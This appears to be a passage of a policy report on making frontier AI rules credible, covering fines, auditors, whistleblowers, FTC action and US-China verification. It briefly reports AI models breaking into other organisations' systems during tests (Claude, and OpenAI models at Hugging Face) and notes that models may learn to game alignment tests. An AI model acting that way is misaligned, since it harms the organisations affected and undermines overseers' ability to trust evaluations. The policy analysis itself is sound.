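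Britain's position is harder to judge because its government has never set a date for legislation. The Tony Blair Institute asked in 2024 for a clear timetable for any later legislation, so that the public and developers would know what to expect. Without one, ministers can keep saying that a bill is coming, and developers have no reason to prepare for it.

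## What makes companies expect a rule to be enforced?

An AI rule can stay in force for decades and change nothing if companies expect to get away with breaking it. The economist Gary Becker set out the basic reasoning in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Let *g* be what a company gains by breaking a rule, *p* the chance that the government catches and punishes it, and *F* the penalty. A company that weighs only money will comply if

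*g* < *p* × *F*.

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, so a $1 million fine would equal about eight minutes of its sales. If the company could gain $50 million by skipping tests that a law required, that fine could not deter it even if the government was certain to find out. A fine of 3 percent of yearly revenue would be $2.04 billion, assuming four quarters of $17 billion, and the company would comply once it put the chance of punishment above about 2.5 percent.

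Legislators have chosen fines of both sizes.

| Law | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | 3% of the previous year's worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more |

New York's legislature first passed fines ten times as large, but Governor Hochul's amendments cut them. Even the original $30 million maximum would have been less than the gain in this example.

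The EU's fine is weaker than it looks against a fast-growing company, because the cap is based on the previous year's revenue. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. If every quarter of 2025 had brought in that much, the Commission could fine it at most about $168 million in 2026. The company would then comply only if it thought the chance of punishment was at least 30 percent.

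The $50 million is invented, and the actual gain from releasing early may be larger. If a new model brought in a tenth of Anthropic's current revenue, releasing it two weeks early would be worth about $260 million. Even the $2.04 billion fine would then deter the company only if the chance of punishment were above 13 percent.

### Costs beyond the fine

Real companies have more to lose than the fine. California's $1 million limit on fines applies to each violation, so a company that broke several duties could pay several times. A court can also issue an injunction ordering a company to obey, and ignoring it is a separate offence. Victims may sue, and so may investors if the company misled them about its safety practices. Banks and hospitals may stop buying from a developer that hid an accident, and some of its researchers may leave. For Anthropic, any of these could cost far more than $1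 million, but most of them depend on somebody discovering what the company did.

Some evidence suggests that enforcing a rule once makes other companies take it seriously. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward studied water pollution from American pulp and paper mills. One additional fine cut violations across a state's mills by about two-thirds in the following year. It affected other mills almost as much as the mill that was fined, apparently because they had learned that the regulator was willing to act. Even a small first fine under a frontier AI law might have a similar effect. However, paper mills regularly measure their discharges and report them to the government, and nobody has a comparable way to measure the danger of an AI model.

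The formula also fails for the worst harms, because a company can't pay more than it owns. If a disaster would already bankrupt the company, one ten times worse carries no larger penalty. Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 article. It is a reason for governments to enforce safety duties before an accident instead of relying on lawsuits afterwards.

### Deciding what counts as a violation

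In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on frontier AI. Khan (2026) examined it clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The blueprint's provisions on testing and whistleblowers refer to "severe risk" without defining it. A company accused of ignoring a severe risk could therefore argue that the risk was not severe, and the regulator would have no definition to cite in response.

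Defining a reportable incident after a law has passed can take years. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks. Four years later, as Khan points out, the government still had no settled definition. AI adds a further difficulty, because a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot see what other people do with the model and so has no incidents to report.

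The state laws avoid part of this problem by holding a company to its own published safety framework, but that gives the company a reason to promise less. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces complaints against Anthropic by Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups behind SB 53. Calvin wrote that Anthropic had supplemented its main safety policy with a weaker "frontier compliance framework", which contained nothing binding on how the company uses models internally. Dario Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility. That may be so, but a prosecutor can only hold a developer to the promises in the document the law covers.

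### Should the law cover models or companies?

A company can also escape a rule by falling outside its scope. SB 53 sets one threshold for the model, 10²⁶ operations, and another for the company's revenue. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, argues that the law should rely mainly on conditions about the company, such as whether it spends more than a set amount on AI research each year. The paper develops Dean Ball's earlier objection to SB 1047.

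They mainly object that training computation has become a poor guide to what a model can do. By their account, OpenAI released o1, which gets better answers by reasoning for longer, weeks after SB 1047's defeat. It came with a much smaller model, o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but would almost certainly have fallen below the bill's threshold.

Computation is also hard to count. Suppose a developer uses 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model and another 0.3 × 10²⁶ to generate artificial training data for it. The model is covered only if the law counts both, for a total of 1.2 × 10²⁶. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise similar questions about failed training runs that a developer restarts, and about models that keep learning after release. Two states could answer these questions differently, and a developer could design its training to stay just under the threshold.

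The paper argues that much of the value of regulation lies in learning about dangerous abilities before they are obvious, possibly while a model is still in training. Legislators might prefer an if-then rule that names the dangerous ability, but such a rule would miss that period because it begins only when somebody has demonstrated the danger.

Spending is easier to check because companies already keep accounts for investors and tax authorities. A law would have to count subsidiaries together, or a developer could avoid the law by splitting itself in two. Covering companies also suits risks that no single model creates, such as an employee stealing research secrets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, concluded from experience that periodic assessments of a whole company are much more promising for risks from misalignment than assessments of one model at release (METR, June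 2026).

A company-based rule would still miss a small developer that built a dangerous model cheaply, and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept some role for rules about models. The most sensible combination is probably to use spending to decide who must keep records and admit inspectors, and a model's abilities to decide which releases need extra tests. The FRONTIER Act already does part of this with its spending threshold.

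### What a company has not noticed

The chance of punishment is several chances multiplied together. Suppose a developer notices half of its serious incidents, the regulator learns about half of those, and one in five of those cases ends in a penalty. The chance that a serious incident is punished is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 5 percent. Doubling the share that the developer notices would deter as much as doubling the fine.

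Anthropic's own record suggests that incidents are hard to notice. On July 30, 2026, it disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts of what the models did. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff came across them in August while assembling material that METR had requested, although METR had not caught the mistake itself. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

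*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's latest report on its own risks, describes another lapse, a gap in Anthropic's safeguards against chemical and biological misuse that the company didn't notice for 11 months.

These admissions are to Anthropic's credit, and a badly designed law could discourage them. If a law fines developers for failing to report what they know but not for failing to look, they do better by not looking. Legislators can require developers to search their records and can set lower penalties for those who confess promptly.

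Regulators also need access to information that companies withhold from the public. Khan observes that under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer would write its own transparency report and decide which parts to withhold as trade secrets or for security. Khan recommends that the regulator receive a confidential, unredacted copy and that someone other than the company settle disputes about redactions. The EU has gone further by letting the Commission fine developers of general-purpose models for giving misleading information or refusing access to a model.

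### People who can report from inside

An employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a company has concealed something. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had told departing staff to promise never to criticise it or risk losing equity they had already earned. This gave OpenAI a powerful way to keep former employees quiet, though one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign. OpenAI dropped the terms after the story came out.

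Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, so they do little for someone who reports a dangerous but legal practice. SB 53 also protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, and it requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns. But its protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a problem by accident would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The RAISE Act has no such protection.

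Khan considers whistleblower protection one of the easiest parts of a federal law to write, because Congress can copy the Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank acts, two laws on corporate fraud. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, informants also receive between 10 and 30 percent of what the government collects if the sanctions exceed $1 million. A single fine under SB 53, even at the maximum, would not exceed that amount. An informant would receive at least $204 million from the $2.04 billion fine in the earlier example, enough to compensate almost anyone for a lost career. Rewards that large might also attract weak or malicious claims, so somebody competent would have to screen them.

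### CAISI's capacity

In the United States, CAISI would probably do that job. In 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million for its predecessor, the AI Safety Institute. Khan reads the draft Great American AI Act as implying about $100 million a year. Khan does not think computing power would be the main limit, since testing a model takes far less of it than training one. CAISI would have to pay for secure facilities for classified work and for specialists whom AI companies also want to hire.

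Most federal salaries are capped just below $200,000, which is much less than a frontier company pays an experienced researcher. *Hugging Face hack shows need for strong US AI testing body* (Whitford, 2026) reports that the day after OpenAI admitted its models had broken into Hugging Face, a White House official said the testing team could "certainly benefit" from more resources but that hiring was difficult. OpenAI's blueprint recommends faster hiring and temporary posts for people from industry. This would bring in knowledge that the government lacks, but a tester who hopes to return to OpenAI next year has a reason to be lenient with it. Khan wants rules on conflicts of interest and a waiting period between jobs.

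Under OpenAI's plan, a shortage of staff at CAISI could let companies release models before their evaluations were finished. The most capable models would have to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release, but if CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Suppose CAISI has two teams, each evaluation takes 40 days, and the deadline is 60 days. If four companies submit models in the same week, the teams would finish two evaluations on day 40 and the other two on day 80. The developers still waiting could release their models on day 60, with the evaluations half done. A developer worried about its results would soon learn to submit when CAISI was busy.

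Khan suggests giving the agency a limited extension when it runs late. A developer could reasonably object to being delayed because the government failed to hire enough people, so the extension should be short and Congress should fund the agency according to the number of releases.

### Who chooses the auditor?

Governments often rely on private auditors for checks their own staff cannot do, and the company being audited usually hires and pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire auditors this way to measure their pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 factories. For about half of the factories, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors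 were 80 percent less likely than those under the usual system to report that a factory was within the limit when it was not. The factories they audited also cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much it mattered who chose the auditor. It is also much easier to repeat a measurement of smoke than of an AI model's intentions. The experiment is still a good reason not to let frontier companies pick their own auditors. Khan recommends that auditors be selected independently and rotated, and asks why the government needs a private auditing industry for roughly five developers. The government could assess them itself if it could find the staff.

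METR's relationship with Anthropic shows how hard it is for evaluators to be independent in such a small field. In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR.

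Anthropic's own standard is narrower. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announced METR's new access that October, requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate. That rules out an obvious financial conflict but does not address friendships. METR has nevertheless published findings that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic, which is some evidence that the ties have not silenced it. The complaint about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic can send its evaluator away and a bank cannot do that to its supervisor.

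### What the auditors found

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, bases its argument on a series of claims, such as that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) judged for METR whether the argument worked.

The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

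What matters most for a rule is that safety may disappear with the next model if it depends on the models' limits. A regulator who read only the conclusion that risk was low would miss this. Jurkovic and colleagues also worked only from Anthropic's internal report, without the deeper access that METR received later. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither.

More access did not mean that the public learned more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

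Anthropic had set a threshold for AI-automated research to give early warning of danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. If a legal if-then rule had depended on the threshold, the company and the regulator could have argued for months about whether it had been crossed. Anthropic had also updated the threshold since its previous report, which a company could not do if the threshold were in a statute.

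An outside review can improve a company's reasoning. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. An auditor can also check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but cannot yet settle the scientific question of whether passing those tests makes a model safe.

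In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR argues that talk of "verifying" safety is premature for this reason. She says companies' claims are too vague to confirm or refute, and that a model may do well on alignment tests because training taught it to game them. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Rival companies could then copy methods that work, and other scientists could judge whether the evaluators were competent or too friendly. The heavily redacted November study, published six weeks after her essay, shows how much of that plan depends on the company's permission. A law could let a regulator decide which redactions were justified.

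### Power to stop a release

Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI could recommend changes to a model but not block it. The developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response, and it might be liable if the model later caused severe harm. Khan thinks this could work for most risks but calls it the weakest point in the design for catastrophic ones, since a lawsuit cannot undo harm such as an engineered epidemic.

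Blocking a release is also a much larger penalty than most fines. If a new model would earn a tenth of Anthropic's revenue, each day of delay would cost the company about $18 million, or 18 times New York's maximum fine for a first offence. The regulator would not have to prove a violation years later, because the developer would need its agreement before selling the model.

Companies may doubt that a regulator will use a power as drastic as a total ban, because officials may be too afraid of the consequences. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that regulators do best with a range of sanctions, starting with persuasion and warnings and rising to the loss of a licence. Companies cooperate with the milder measures because the regulator could go further. If a regulator could only impose a $1 million fine or a total ban, the fine would often be too weak and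 the ban too drastic. Orders to fix a specific fault, or to limit a model to certain customers, would give it some options in between.

Anthropic says it supports giving the government power to block AI models. Its framework, published eight days after OpenAI's, proposed testing like the Federal Aviation Administration's, in which the government could prevent or reverse the deployment of a model that failed. But Calvin thought a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress, and that later leaked, set "an enormously high bar" for blocking a model. Mowshowitz thought the draft was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, and might be no better than passing nothing because it would override so much state law. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the draft better. The value of a company's support for such a power depends on the standard of proof, because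 a regulator who can act only on near-certain evidence of catastrophe will hardly ever act.

### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The government can already punish some bad conduct without a new AI law. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the investigation had begun in the summer and the agency wanted documents about incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic warned that the investigation might be costly and force the company to change how it designs models.

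The FTC is relying on its long-standing authority over unfair or deceptive business practices. The law professor Gregory Dickinson recommends this approach for new technology in general in *Law Proofing the Future*. He argues that fraud is still fraud when a computer is involved, and that special rules for each invention tend to favour large companies and go out of date. The subpoenas partly support his argument, because they can reach documents that the state laws do not require companies to publish, and the agency did not have to wait for Congress to define a frontier model.

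But consumer law covers only part of the danger, because a company that skips careful testing has deceived its customers only if it promised to test. The FTC also usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice. Instead, it obtains an order forbidding the conduct and can seek penalties if the company breaks the order. This can take years, which is a long time in AI. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating an order from 2012.

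Dickinson also warns that officials may enforce technology rules selectively, and a broad ban on "unfair" practices gives them wide discretion to do so. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration when the FTC began its investigation. The agency also subpoenaed OpenAI, which makes retaliation a less likely explanation, but a company that suspects retaliation will conclude that staying on good terms with the White House is its safest course.

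## Can one country's rules be credible if its rivals do not follow them?

A fine in California or Brussels has little effect on a developer that sells nothing there. For this reason, some politicians oppose strict rules even though they accept that AI is dangerous and that their own government could enforce a rule. They argue that if American companies slow down, Chinese companies will take the lead and the danger will be the same or worse. In the summer of 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the same argument to companies, since any laboratory that slows down alone risks losing to the others.

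### The argument in numbers

Two hypothetical rival countries, A and B, must each decide whether to hold back AI development or race. The table shows A's rating of each outcome, followed by B's, with 4 as the best.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If country B holds back, country A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. A therefore races whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. They end up with 2 each, although both would prefer 3 each. Promises don't help, because each country would gain by breaking its own. A government can solve this problem among its own companies by making all of them hold back, but nobody can force the United States and China to hold back.

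The answer changes if racing might cause a catastrophe that hurts both countries. Suppose the expected harm to each is 2 points if one country races and 2.5 if both do.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | −1, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, −1 | −0.5, −0.5 |

Now A prefers to hold back if B does too. But A still races if it expects B to race, because −0.5 is better than −1. The two countries could end up both holding back or both racing, depending on what each expects of the other. If a second racer added more than one point to the danger, each country would do best to hold back whatever the other did.

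This works only if both countries fear the catastrophe. If B's leaders think the danger is exaggerated, the first table still applies to them and they will race, and A will probably race too. An American who wants a slowdown therefore has reason to care what officials in Beijing believe about loss of control.

Detecting cheating can help even if neither country fears a catastrophe. Suppose the countries in the first table agree to hold back for ten years. If both keep the agreement, each gets 3 points a year, or 30 in total. A country that cheats from the start gets 4 points a year until the other notices and starts racing, after which both get 2. If the other notices after one year, the cheater gets 22 points in total. Cheating earns more points than keeping the agreement only if it goes unnoticed for more than five years.

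This arithmetic holds only if a short lead isn't decisive. If the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the other permanently, a year of undetected cheating might be enough, so inspectors would have to discover it within weeks.

### Cheap rules and expensive ones

How much a country loses by regulating alone depends on the rule. A company that reports incidents spends some staff time, so a foreign rival that reports nothing gains almost no advantage. A month of government testing before release gives rivals a larger advantage because it delays sales, but the developer can meanwhile use the new model to build the next one. A pause gives rivals the largest advantage because research stops. Some rules even help the country that adopts them alone. For example, if American companies protect their model weights better, the weights will be harder for foreign spies to steal.

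A politician who rejects incident reporting because of China should therefore have to explain what China would gain if the rule were adopted. China is a much better reason to oppose a long pause by one country.

A country that is ahead can also delay somewhat without losing its lead. If American developers led by eight months, they could spend three of those months on safety and still be ahead. However, nobody can measure the lead precisely, and a lead over China doesn't help a company whose closest competitor is also American.

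Koonin expects countries to abandon agreements that become costly. He cites the Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris climate agreements, which governments signed before withdrawing, revising their commitments or missing their targets. He thinks agreements on AI would be harder to sustain because a country that falls behind loses military power as well as money.

### What could inspectors check?

Verification means checking that a company or country is following a rule without relying on its word. The most detailed study of how countries might do this for AI is *Verification for International AI Governance*, published in July 2025 by Harack, Trager and colleagues in an Oxford-led team. AI developers need chips, data and algorithms, and the study concentrates on chips because they are the only physical objects of the three.

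Training a frontier model also takes many chips. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. A developer would need about 32,000 of them running for 90 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53. The chips and their cooling would use as much electricity as more than 30,000 American homes. A developer could use fewer chips if they were newer, but a site like this is still hard to hide from satellites or from anyone watching the power supply.

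Satellites can show that a data centre exists, but not what its chips are computing. Inspectors need the host country's cooperation to learn that. Harack and colleagues assessed which agreements countries could verify in 2025 and which they could verify after five years of serious work.

| Example of an agreement | In 2025 | After five years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge about AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
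| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

An agreement to slow frontier development would come under the third row, so it would need new equipment. One scheme in the study has two parts: purpose-built monitoring devices in data centres, and a separate data centre that both countries have checked and can trust with secret material. In outline, such a system might work like this:

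1. Inspectors count the chips at each declared site and attach sealed devices to the connections between them.
2. The devices record a digital fingerprint of the data passing through, which doesn't reveal the data itself.
3. The host country declares what its chips were doing.
4. The trusted data centre repeats a random sample of the declared work and checks that the results match the fingerprints.

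A secret training run would then show up as computing that the declared work did not account for, and inspectors would not need to see the model. This matters because governments and companies will not open their data centres if inspection means handing over their secrets.

Harack and colleagues point to the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their shorter- and intermediate-range land-based missiles. New ways of checking missiles had made such a treaty possible. Each side stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. The inspections ended in 2001, and in 2019 the United States left the treaty after accusing Russia of building a banned missile. Good inspection can reveal cheating, but other countries still have to decide how to respond.

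### "No IAEA for AI"

Koonin thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons fails because AI is much harder to monitor. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can inspect reactors and weigh uranium, and a nuclear test shakes the ground. He considers biological weapons harder to monitor than nuclear weapons but easier than AI, because companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences. With AI, anyone can copy a model in seconds, researchers publish most of the necessary knowledge, and companies use similar chips for advertising and weather forecasts. He writes that an outsider could not distinguish training a 70-billion-parameter model on a rented cluster from running a weather forecast.

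That example is well short of the frontier. Meta trained a Llama 3 model of that size on about 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the training took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, a sixteenth of California's threshold. Koonin is also mainly describing what outsiders could see without permission. Harack and colleagues agree that outsiders couldn't see much, which is why they want devices inside the data centres.

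But small models keep improving. Harack and colleagues deliberately assumed that algorithms would advance quickly and that developers could spread training across many small sites with little loss. Inspectors would then have to cover small data centres too, which would make the scheme more expensive and give cheats more places to hide. Inspectors also cannot take back a model once its developer has published the weights.

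Koonin also objects that democracies would comply openly, while secretive authoritarian states could choose whether to comply. Sealed devices would reduce this problem at declared sites, but a government could build an undeclared site. The best way to find it might be to track chips from the factory and look for missing ones. Tracking becomes harder as China makes more of its own chips. In November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips because China was trying to build its own supply, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also thought China was probably many years behind.

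Even on the optimistic view, the equipment for verifying a slowdown would take years to build, so governments that start building it only when they want a slowdown will have no way to verify one.

### The employees' request

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Automated development means AI systems doing the research that produces their successors.

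Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* lists 1,224 signatories. An earlier copy of the list, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had 1,134, 267 of them anonymous. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. One estimate based on LinkedIn staff numbers found that only about 10 percent of staff signed at Anthropic, 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google DeepMind.

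Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. OpenAI said that AI might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and offered to help develop the tools to do so. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording, which makes its support less surprising.

Dean Ball, by then head of strategic futures at OpenAI, also signed. He wrote that he didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that it would be negligent not to plan for one. He thought an agreement could begin with just the United States and China. This broadly fits his earlier views, since he has long supported preparing for dangers while opposing early limits on AI itself.

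Experts told Nolan that a worried company that slowed down on its own would lose ground to less cautious rivals, and that the companies wanted a neutral party to check that everyone was slowing down together. This is a good reason for a company not to stop for a year, but it doesn't excuse companies from taking smaller steps alone. Axios reported that the Hugging Face breach had led OpenAI to pause its own model training, and Anthropic had held back Mythos in April. Mowshowitz argues that the companies would benefit from moving more of their staff to safety research even if their rivals did not.

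A company also gives up very little by asking for tools. It could show more commitment by promising to slow down if named competitors did the same and outsiders could verify the slowdown. That promise would be safe because it wouldn't bind the company if the others refused. The sponsors of the state laws asked for something similar in September. Companies would need legal advice first because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, a problem one of the OpenAI signatories raised.

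Nate Soares of MIRI thought the statement was too mild. He compared its line that a better future "is not guaranteed" to engineers saying that a bridge's safety is not guaranteed when some put its chance of collapse between 2 and 20 percent and others put it over 90. Mowshowitz replied that the vagueness was deliberate and had won more signatures. The signatures are good evidence that many insiders want the option of slowing down, but because the wording is vague, someone who hopes never to use that option could also have signed.

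### Rules as a way to compete

Governments fear that rules will weaken them against rivals, but they also use rules to gain an advantage. In *AI Regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2024) analyse this as a game between governments and companies. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies decide whether to comply or evade. If they evade, the government either enforces the rule harder, perhaps beyond its borders, or tolerates the evasion. A company that finds the rules too burdensome can leave the market, as Google did in China.

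With many countries playing at once, a strict government risks losing companies to places with looser rules. It can respond by closing its market to products that don't comply, but then companies have to build different versions for different countries, and everyone pays more. In a later summary of their work, Lancieri and colleagues describe four possible results:

- Countries keep different rules and put up with some evasion.
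- Governments agree on common rules.
- Companies follow one large market's strict rules everywhere, as Apple did when the EU required USB-C chargers.
- Countries insist on separate systems, and companies build separate products or leave.

They expected countries to go their own way on matters such as computing infrastructure and training data, and to cooperate where it benefited them. They saw President Trump's deregulation as an attempt to attract AI companies, and China's control of data and foreign models as a way to keep its own system independent.

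The framework is hard to disprove because its four results cover nearly everything that could happen. The forecast is easier to test, and American chip controls fit it well. But Lancieri and colleagues also thought European rules were unlikely to become a world standard soon, and there are some signs that they were too pessimistic. Most leading developers signed the EU's code of practice, and OpenAI asked California to accept it as proof of compliance.

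If companies will follow a large market's rules to keep selling there, a country doesn't always need its rivals' agreement. The EU can fine a foreign developer or restrict its sales, so a company that wants European customers has to take EU rules seriously. The threat does not work on a foreign army, or on a laboratory that does no business in Europe and whose models can be downloaded from anywhere.

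### China's offer

In 2026, China publicly supported international rules more strongly than the United States did. President Xi Jinping announced a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on July 17, with 29 founding members (People's Daily, *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body*, 2026). He wanted the United Nations to have an important role and promised developing countries 5,000 places on training courses. He also said that AI must always stay under human control (Ma and Zhang, *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC*, 2026). His complaint about "overstretching the national security concept" was presumably aimed at American limits on chip sales.

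At the White House in September, Xi again called for safeguards while Trump resisted them, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump rejected global regulation outright when the two met in Shenzhen on November 19. American officials therefore cannot easily blame the lack of global rules on a Chinese refusal to discuss them.

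But a country that is behind and wants better chips loses little by calling for cooperation. Neither account of the Shanghai speech mentions inspections of Chinese data centres or limits on how fast Chinese companies may develop AI. An offer to admit inspectors would be much better evidence that China was willing to slow down.

The US and China have agreed on a few modest steps. In September they decided to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents and planned a dialogue on AI for November (ABC News, *China and the US agree*, 2026). Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how this would work. Harack and colleagues also think verification is hardest for weapons, so each country would mostly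 have to take the other's word. In the same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed using it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails":

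- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The compact is not yet binding. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them help from Britain's AI Security Institute, which was due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 met in Miami in December.

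A country that requires disclosure and independent checks loses little ground to its rivals, which should make these rules easier to agree on. The guardrail on control could make it lose far more. If a developer could not show that people would be able to stop a system that improves itself, following the guardrail would mean not building the system. The announcement does not say who would decide this or what would happen to a country that went ahead anyway.

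The G20 works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding, so the United States could block the compact or sign it and do nothing. *The AI Prosperity Compact*, from a G20 meeting in North Carolina in September 2026, began with productivity and economic growth.

Britain plans to seek this agreement before introducing its own AI law, Business Quarter reported. That order makes sense for a limit on how fast companies develop AI, which would put British developers at a disadvantage if other countries ignored it. It makes less sense for incident reports and outside checks, which Illinois required by law without first seeking China's agreement.
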